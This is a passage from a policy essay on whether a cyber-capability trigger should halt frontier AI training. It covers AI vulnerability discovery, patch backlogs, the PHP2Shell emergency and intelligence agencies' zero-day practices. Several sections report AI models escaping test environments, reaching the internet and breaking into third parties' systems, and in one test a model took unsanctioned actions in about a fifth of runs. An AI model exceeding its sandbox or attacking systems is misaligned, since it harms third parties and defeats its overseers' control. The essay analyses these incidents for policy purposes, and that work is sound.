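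Another possible trigger, based on the September pause, is to halt training whenever a model gets out of its assigned environment. This is easier to judge than a capability, since a model either reached the live internet or it didn't, and fixing the flaw that let it out is a natural condition for resuming. But this trigger acts only after an escape, and the first escape could be serious. It also gives developers a reason not to look very hard for escapes. It would work better as an addition to a capability threshold than as a replacement.

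### The same summer at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its scaling policy has no cyber threshold. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and at first reported three intrusions into real systems, according to 北京商报. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude hadn't technically escaped, because the test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

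Three intrusions in 141,000 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, but most of those runs presumably gave the models no way to reach the internet, so the rate is little evidence of what they would do with access. In the AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that the institute also recorded 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

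On 14 August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's slowdown, which OpenAI announced four days later. Around the beginning of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents reported in late July. If the pause began promptly, it was probably still under way or had just ended when the risk report came out. Anthropic's argument and its pause are compatible, since a company may choose to stop without thinking that it has to, but people who read the report in August would have got the wrong impression of what Anthropic was doing.

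Anthropic's pause was partial too. 北京商报 reported that the company froze the configuration of some RL environments and suspended non-essential training. Nolan adds that Anthropic built a system to block escape attempts automatically and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

The company with a written cyber trigger and the company without one both paused some training for a few weeks after similar incidents. These are only two cases, and each company knew that customers, staff and investors were watching the other. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also just signed a letter asking for a way to slow development. Still, the similar responses are some evidence that OpenAI's threshold had less effect on its decisions than the incidents did.

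In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In Anthropic's incident, too, the mistake was an outside tester's, so a law that requires independent testing would also have to regulate how testers contain the models.

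### The European Commission's response

These incidents happened just as European regulators were gaining the power to act on them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

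By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority.

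The exemption looks most plausible for OpenAI's research prototype, which was never going to be a product, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which took part in the same break-in. According to OpenAI's compliance document, the company's processes under European and Californian law cover models it has deployed externally, and internal ones "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. OpenAI could hardly deny that the July incident involved such a risk, but it could still dispute whether a test counts as deployment.

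Even if the Commission wins that argument, its main sanctions target sales. A company barred from selling a model in Europe could keep training the next one in the United States. The threat of a ban might still change how it trains, because few developers would want to spend heavily on a model they couldn't sell in Europe.

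## What defenders would lose if training stopped

Any halt would deprive defenders of the stronger models that developers would otherwise have trained. How much they would lose depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders.

When someone finds a software flaw, an attacker could write an exploit for it and the software's maker could write a patch. Who gains depends on who finds the flaw first, how quickly the maker writes a fix and how quickly customers install it. Makers try to stay ahead of attackers through coordinated disclosure, which means keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but the secret is easy to give away. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a public code change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" already gives attackers the information they need.

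Installation matters most once the patch is public. If a customer takes 90 days to install it, and attackers take 30 days to work out the flaw from the patch and write an exploit, the customer is exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the customer is no faster, the exposure rises to 89 days. A 90-day delay is typical even for flaws attackers are using, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Vulnerabilities Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). A model that speeds up both sides' technical work can therefore leave defenders worse off, because much of their delay comes from testing, downtime and approvals.

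Attackers seem to be getting faster at exploiting flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat analysts found hackers getting better at using AI to study patches. The analysts attributed 2026's rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers have tried to help defenders by giving them the strongest models first. Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. The project's partners, which include companies and open-source projects, search their own software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic also searches open-source programs. Six outside security firms check some of the findings before each program's maintainers receive a report.

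OpenAI's trusted access programme vets users instead of relying on a short list of partners. People who can show they do legitimate security work get models, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, that refuse fewer hacking requests. The programme can reach a small security firm that would never be invited into Glasswing, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in.

Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle, another partner, was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A partner bank also used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic chose these examples, so they probably show the programme at its best.

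### More flaws than anyone can fix

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said AI-assisted searching was responsible for most of what the company was seeing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

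VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, much the same share as before. At that rate, an increase in the total from 48,150 to 100,222 means an increase in exploited flaws from about 670 to about 1,400.

Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide one count by the other, because more organisations can now issue the identifiers used to record flaws, so the recorded total would have grown somewhat even if nobody had searched harder. Google's analysts avoid this problem by using a much narrower count of exploited flaws. They found 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. At the 2026 pace, the total for the year would be about 212, an increase of two-thirds.

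The flaws that Anthropic's models find may be less useful to attackers than most. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. At the usual rate of 1.4 per cent, they would have exploited about six, and two or fewer would happen by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. But many of these flaws are recent, and attackers may not have got to them yet.

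Repairs have fallen far behind reports of flaws. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a fix rate of about 4 per cent (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, and a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026) gives an earlier count.

| Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
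|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| VulnCheck, from the ledger of 2 November 2026 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains the gap between the two figures. VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's 12 per cent is probably the better estimate of what share of the flaws have a fix, but neither figure shows how many users installed one. Both also leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products, which may be the most valuable part of the programme. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it some reason to judge the programme harshly.

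According to Anthropic's figures, the number of reported but unfixed flaws tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500 in just over five months. Maintainers fixed roughly 100 a month during that time. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if they received no new reports.

Some reports in the backlog don't describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, the lead maintainer of curl concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, while the other nine were still pending. False reports also slow down repairs, because someone has to read them before dismissing them.

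Anthropic has described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Other projects show that repair can go faster with enough staff or better reports. *IBM and Red Hat Fix 400+ Security Vulnerabilities* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the two companies fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. According to Cornelißen's project, which checks every finding before reporting it, maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 per cent of its 120 reports. The sample is small and comes from an interested party, but it suggests that maintainers respond well to reports they can trust.

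### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites, briefly threatened much of the web. An outside audit had drawn attention to the flaw in 2024, but PHP's engineers couldn't agree on a fix. They worried about breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash a server and forcing changes on many independent extensions (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Work kept stalling because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

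On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that flaw and a related one. Calif had used AI to help develop working exploits, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The foundation made the repair its top priority and gave the patch privately to large web hosts and software distributors so they could prepare before attackers learned of the problem.

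The secret began to leak shortly before the public release. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Rumours spread on social media on 19 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Early on 21 October, the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix before the foundation did, which let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of exploitation justified the early release, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up.

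The foundation published the fix later that day, one day ahead of schedule. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed.

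The feared wave of break-ins didn't come. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity soon after the release, while *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) described successful attacks as limited. Both can be true if attackers tried many servers but got into few. The worst reported case is in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), which links Chinese hackers to 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network with US government ties.

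Whittaker credits both the private distribution of the patch and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another PHP flaw reopened the same route for attackers in November.

PHP's defenders had known about one of the two flaws since 2024, so finding it was not what held them back. AI helped by proving with a working exploit how dangerous the flaw was, which ended the engineers' argument over whether to risk a fix. An attacker would have wanted the same exploit. The repair still took 71 days from Calif's report, even though it was the foundation's top priority.

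### What stronger models would add

A training halt would leave defenders with the models they already have. Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access programme could continue. Defenders would lose only whatever additional help they would have got from the stronger models that developers would otherwise have trained.

That difference is probably small for finding ordinary flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Most of the surge came from other researchers and companies using AI tools, and it has already produced more reports than maintainers can handle. Doubling the number of reports would do little for security if the number of repairs stayed the same.

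The difference is larger for well-defended software. GPT-6 Astra broke a hardened browser, and a stronger model would presumably find flaws that Astra missed. A few of these flaws could matter more than thousands in obscure programs.

Stronger models might also help with the work that is holding defenders back. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview had probably improved on false alarms, and further progress there would save maintainers time. Patch-writing also has plenty of room to improve, since the study of DARPA's contest found faulty AI-written patches. Maintainers who can't trust a patch have to review it line by line, and may find it quicker to write their own.

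This is the best argument that a halt would hurt defenders, but defenders could get some of the same improvement without a new frontier model. They could build better automatic tests, use more computing power to check each patch, or have several existing models review one another's work. Developers could also train a smaller model to specialise in repairs. The enforceable version of the Beijing sentence would allow that training as long as the specialist was less capable than the model that set off the trigger. A regulator would still have to test the specialist's hacking ability.

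Further training would help defenders least with installing patches. An AI agent could test a patch on a copy of a hospital's systems and prepare the update, and a better agent would make fewer mistakes, but the hospital would still have to decide when it could safely switch the systems off.

In the short run, restricting a finished model may hurt defenders more than halting the training of the next one. They lose a tool that already exists, whereas a model that has only begun training might not have helped them for months. A trigger that both halted training and banned the release of finished models would therefore need an exception for vetted defenders to avoid unnecessary harm.

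### Time to patch or time for others to search

The Glasswing figures cast doubt on one argument for a halt, that it would give maintainers time to catch up. Existing models would keep finding flaws. Between late May and early November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. If both rates stayed the same during a six-month halt, maintainers would receive another 3,900 reports and release 600 fixes, and the backlog would grow from about 4,500 to about 7,800.

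To catch up, maintainers would need more people or far fewer bad reports. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more reports with about the same number of contributors, and the foundation has asked companies that rely on PHP to pay for security work. Without that money, maintainers would mostly keep falling behind during a halt. A halt could still help by keeping attackers from getting stronger models while defenders worked through the most serious flaws.

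Whether flaws stay hidden in the meantime depends on how likely two groups are to find the same one. The PHP case suggests this is quite likely for flaws that existing models can find, since several organisations found the same pair within months. Whittaker thinks some skilled attackers may also have found the pair independently or stolen the details. Waiting to repair flaws like these is dangerous whether or not training stops.

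VulnCheck argues that Anthropic's ledger shows the same danger, because entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of the company's own findings. The increase therefore reflects Anthropic's bookkeeping more than how often outsiders find the same flaws.

For flaws that only a stronger model could find, what defenders would lose depends mainly on who takes part in the halt. If every developer stopped, most of those flaws would stay hidden from both attackers and defenders, although human experts or better use of existing models might turn up some. If one company or country stopped while others continued, its defenders might lose the chance to find the flaws first, and a rival's intelligence service could keep secret any it found.

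### Does the advantage eventually pass to defenders?

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their code before they release it, which attackers usually can't do. Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite this way in 2024. A large software company can also spend more on searching its products than most criminals can. One patch protects every customer who installs it, and many browsers and phones install patches automatically. If companies remove old flaws faster than they add new ones, attackers will have to work harder to find each one that remains.

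On this view, models currently find flaws faster than people can repair them, and better models are the solution. A long halt could prolong the problem. This is a serious objection to stopping for years, but a much weaker one to a halt of a few weeks or months, because better repair tools might not have reached most maintainers in that time anyway.

One counterargument is that the supply of flaws may not run out, because programmers are using AI to write new code quickly, and new code brings new mistakes. Fixes can also be incomplete, as PHP's second emergency showed. Each published patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, so a company that repairs ten times as many flaws endangers customers who don't install the patches promptly.

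Many systems will never get a patch. PHP's developers fixed only version 8.2 and later because they no longer support older versions. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 (15 per cent) of them on unsupported versions. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the fix. These are estimates of exposure, and some of the machines may be hard to attack for other reasons.

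Industrial and medical equipment is often harder to fix than a website. A pump controller may run for decades, its maker may have gone out of business, and the operator may be unable to stop the pump for an update. Owners can disconnect such equipment or put it behind a firewall, but they have to know it is there, and firewalls have flaws too. Better models can help owners watch for intruders, but a patch doesn't help if the equipment can't install it, so stronger attackers are a more lasting problem for this equipment than for browsers.

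The balance will therefore probably shift in different directions for different systems. A browser company with automatic updates would lose the most from a halt, while a water company with 20-year-old controllers would lose little and might be safer during it. Most proposals for a cyber trigger are meant to prevent disasters at organizations like the water company.

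## Why intelligence agencies want the capability the trigger would stop

Intelligence agencies have their own reason to want frontier training to continue, because frontier models now find flaws that agencies can use to break into foreign networks. An agency that discovers a flaw in a pump controller, for example, can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone. Agencies sometimes keep quiet instead so that they can use the flaw. Makers usually sell the same controller at home and abroad, so keeping quiet also leaves water companies in the agency's own country exposed.

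### What agencies do with zero-days

According to *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026), most governments hack to guard against foreign threats, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries. Zero-days matter most against careful targets, who install every patch and rarely fall for a fake email. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, used four of them. Journalists and researchers attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it.

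A zero-day loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of it and releases a patch. Using one is risky because a defender who records the attack can work out the flaw, then report it or reuse it against someone else. Agencies therefore save their best zero-days for targets that justify the risk. Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference in 2016 that his staff depended on zero-days less than people assumed, because persistence and known flaws usually got them in. A halt to training would therefore not stop an agency like the NSA from hacking.

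### How the United States decides what to keep

A vulnerability equities process is a government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for its own use. The American one has existed in some form since 2008, according to Threatpost. The White House published its charter in November 2017, after critics had alleged that major cyberattacks used flaws the government had withheld, as Inside Privacy explains. It works as follows:

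1. An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The agency describes the flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat informs the agencies on the Equities Review Board. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) lists members including the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security and Commerce.
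3. The agencies deliberate for five days, or less if somebody is already using the flaw in attacks, according to Gizmodo.
4. The board tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, the members vote, and an agency that disagrees can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven business days when possible. If it keeps the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

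The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much access the flaw gives and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, and against effects on relations with companies and allies. The charter assigns no weights to these factors, but it favors disclosure as being in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", as quoted in International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.

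The exemptions may matter more than the preference. An agency can withhold a flaw from review if a sensitive operation depends on it, or if an agreement with a foreign partner or private supplier restricts what the agency may share. Before the charter existed, the FBI paid an outside group to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. The process also leaves out misconfigurations and features that work as designed but are easy to abuse.

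The public learns little about the results. The charter requires an annual report, but only parts of it have to be public. The first figures, published in 2025, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. They don't include the number it kept. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that passed through its own review, but even a very high percentage is weak evidence of safety if the remaining few are the most dangerous.

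The process also has no basis in law. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), warned that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Senators introduced a bill that year to write the process into law, but Congress never passed it.

### Britain and China

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an account in 2018 of how it decides whether to disclose the flaws it finds. Technical experts consider each flaw first, and harder cases go to more senior boards. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, chairs the committee that oversees them. The default is to disclose, as in the United States. The exemptions include flaws that allies have already reviewed, and flaws in products whose makers no longer support them. The second exemption is reasonable if nobody can write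 a patch, but it covers the kind of old industrial equipment that would stay exposed longest.

China regulates companies instead. Under a rule that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rule restricts publication before a fix exists and forbids anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, could obtain these reports. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days.

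American and British agencies decide what to do with security flaws that they found, bought or received from partners. Chinese agencies may also learn of flaws that companies found for defensive purposes. If those companies use better AI to search their products, the Chinese state could learn of more unpatched flaws without training or buying a model itself.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a computer remotely without anyone clicking on anything. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years and had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

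The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, EternalBlue, a month later. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread and then encrypted victims' files. The American and British governments said the attackers worked for North Korea. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and Britain's National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A researcher stopped the main outbreak by registering a web address that the worm checked before running.

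NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, used the same exploit in June. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

The NSA shares the blame with the victims, who had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry appeared. But if the agency had disclosed the flaw several years earlier, far more computers would have had the fix, and the thieves would have got a much less useful exploit. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published its charter amid concern over the loss of these tools.

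The risk of theft also applies to AI models. A government that exempted its own contractor from a training halt would have to protect a model that could write many exploits like EternalBlue. The NSA, which has perhaps the most experience of keeping such exploits secret, failed to protect EternalBlue.

### How long a secret flaw stays secret

Keeping a flaw is more dangerous if somebody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-days that the research organisation RAND had obtained from a private group of exploit developers. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years (SiliconANGLE, 2017). Writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

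RAND estimated that outsiders independently discovered 5.7 per cent of stockpiled zero-day vulnerabilities each year. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, note that the rate changes considerably with the interval examined. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* (2017) inferred from RAND's estimate that disclosure may protect people only modestly, so stockpiling could be reasonable.

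Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted flaws that more than one person had reported and found more overlap, with rates of 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for recent flaws in Android, Google's phone software. The original version, published three months earlier, combined such rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile and suggested that flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure depends heavily on the size of the stockpile, which outsiders can only guess.

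The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's came from specialists who wanted exploits that would last, while many of those studied by Herr and colleagues came from popular products that large numbers of people searched for flaws to earn rewards. Herr and colleagues also found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. Their percentages are therefore not annual rates, and treating them that way gives only a rough comparison.

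If others find a fraction r of a stockpile each year, the share that remains exclusive after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ.

| Rediscovery per year | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 5 years | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% | 11.8 years |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, overall) | 87% | 51% | 5.1 years |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 78% | 29% | 2.8 years |
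| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 3% | 1 year |

Even the first row may overstate how much of a stockpile stays secret. A constant loss of 5.7 per cent a year implies an average life of about 17 years, but RAND measured 6.9 years. At a constant rate of loss, an average life of 6.9 years would leave only about 48 per cent of the stockpile secret after five years. Neither estimate includes thefts like the one that exposed EternalBlue.

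### What AI does to a stockpile

Nobody has published a reliable rediscovery rate for 2026, so the 50 per cent is only an illustration. The rate has probably risen, though, because more people are searching, as the overlapping PHP discoveries showed, and many of them use the same few models, which will tend to find the same mistakes. An AI agent might also find overnight a flaw that stayed hidden for nine years because it was tedious to look for.

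AI also makes lost exploits quicker to replace. To keep 100 exclusive exploits, an agency that loses 5.7 per cent of them a year has to write about six new ones annually. At RAND's median of 22 days each, that takes about 125 days of work. If the agency loses 50 per cent, it has to write 50 new exploits, which takes 1,100 days. But if a model cuts the time to one day each, the agency needs only 50 days, fewer than the 125 it needed before AI. This estimate excludes the time spent finding the flaws and checking the model's work. One day per exploit is still plausible, since GPT-6 Astra produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

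AI-assisted searches also seem to find the kinds of flaw that agencies want. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, as EternalBlue did. Its report *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes AI as changing both the types of flaw people find and how quickly they find them.

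An agency therefore has more reason to disclose the software flaws it has kept secret, because rivals will soon find them, and more reason to want the strongest model, because it needs to find replacements. A halt that every country observed would slow the rate at which an agency loses the flaws it holds, but would also make new ones harder to find. It would suit an agency with a large stockpile better than one counting on new models to catch up.

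The American equities process was not designed for this volume. Its board disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, whereas Anthropic alone was reporting about 650 a month to maintainers in 2026. If the NSA ran a similar search, the board could hardly spend five days on each result. It would have to approve whole categories at once, or let the agency decide which flaws were worth submitting. Healey and Daniel, who oversaw the process at the White House under President Obama, argue that it must change because of the number of flaws AI is finding.

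### Government use of the strongest models in 2026

The NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview by April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons. The NSA's British counterparts had access to the model through the AI Security Institute.

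Defensive use is better documented than offensive use. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. Officials later said the model had found flaws quickly but had not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. That is a much weaker claim, but still a troubling one for the people responsible for those systems.

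The evidence for offensive use comes from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a *Financial Times* report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency was using it for offensive operations. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations. In August, the *New York Times* described the NSA's use as experimental. According to a summary of that account in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and checking whether the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Looking for weaknesses in foreign networks is preparation for an attack, but it doesn't prove that one took place.

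Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that month that the agency wanted "access to all the models". A presidential directive in June had told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The agencies have to rely on suppliers for these models. Nguyen, previously the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz, both of the Council on Foreign Relations, describe the United States as a large customer for a technology it can't replicate or easily abandon. Parts of the NSA felt the effects of this dependence when they temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls.

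Agencies may also compete with other defenders for access to a scarce model. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and these organisations.

### A government threshold that stops nothing

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created an official cyber threshold for frontier models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Washington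 Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set this period at 90 days.

Crossing this threshold doesn't oblige anyone to stop anything. The main consequence is that the government may get the model early. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing, and it sets no condition for resuming training because it doesn't require a pause.

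Developers can't refuse the designation, even though they can refuse access. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objecting that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest". Secrecy keeps the answers from models and protects what the NSA knows about attacking networks. It also means that neither a developer nor a foreign government that was supposed to halt at the same time could check a decision to halt the developer's training.

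Civilian testing offers an alternative. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced the latest agreements, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards. But the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office refers to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, outsiders lost access to CAISI's results just as the more important government results became classified.

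The programme also excludes open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers about the exclusion on the same day that its national cyber director promoted American open models abroad. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds because nobody can withdraw open-weight models after release.

The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. The programme, called Gold Eagle, launched in July (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, considered the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Treasury had to consult the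 NSA's director, among other officials, in forming it. Participation is voluntary, unlike reporting under China's rule, but companies might reasonably want a written guarantee that no agency will use their flaws before the patch is ready.

### The same agency as tester and customer

The NSA is an obvious candidate to run the tests for a cyber trigger. It knows what real intrusions require, can test models against classified networks and doesn't sell AI. But it also uses the models, so whether it prefers a low or high threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Under the June order, a low threshold suits the agency because it brings in more models early. If the same designation halted training, the agency would have a reason to set the threshold high, because a low one would cut off its supply of future models.

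A drafter could reduce this conflict by giving the decision to a civilian body and having the NSA supply difficult targets and expert advice. Britain has partly done this, since the AI Security Institute is separate from GCHQ, though the institute also provides the access that British intelligence uses. The separation would have little effect unless it included budgets and staff.

Agencies would probably also seek an exemption, like the federal one in California's law or the one for sensitive operations in the American equities process. Letting an agency keep using an existing model would do little damage to a training halt, but letting a company train a stronger model for the agency would largely defeat it, because the new model could escape or be stolen as easily as one trained for sale. Rival governments would also assume that the exempt model was for use against them.

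### The case for restraint

A country that depends heavily on computers may have more to lose from hacking than it gains. The United States has excellent hackers, but its hospitals, banks and water companies run the same software as everyone else. In an article presented in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. She wants governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure and repair before adversaries use the flaws that AI can now find.

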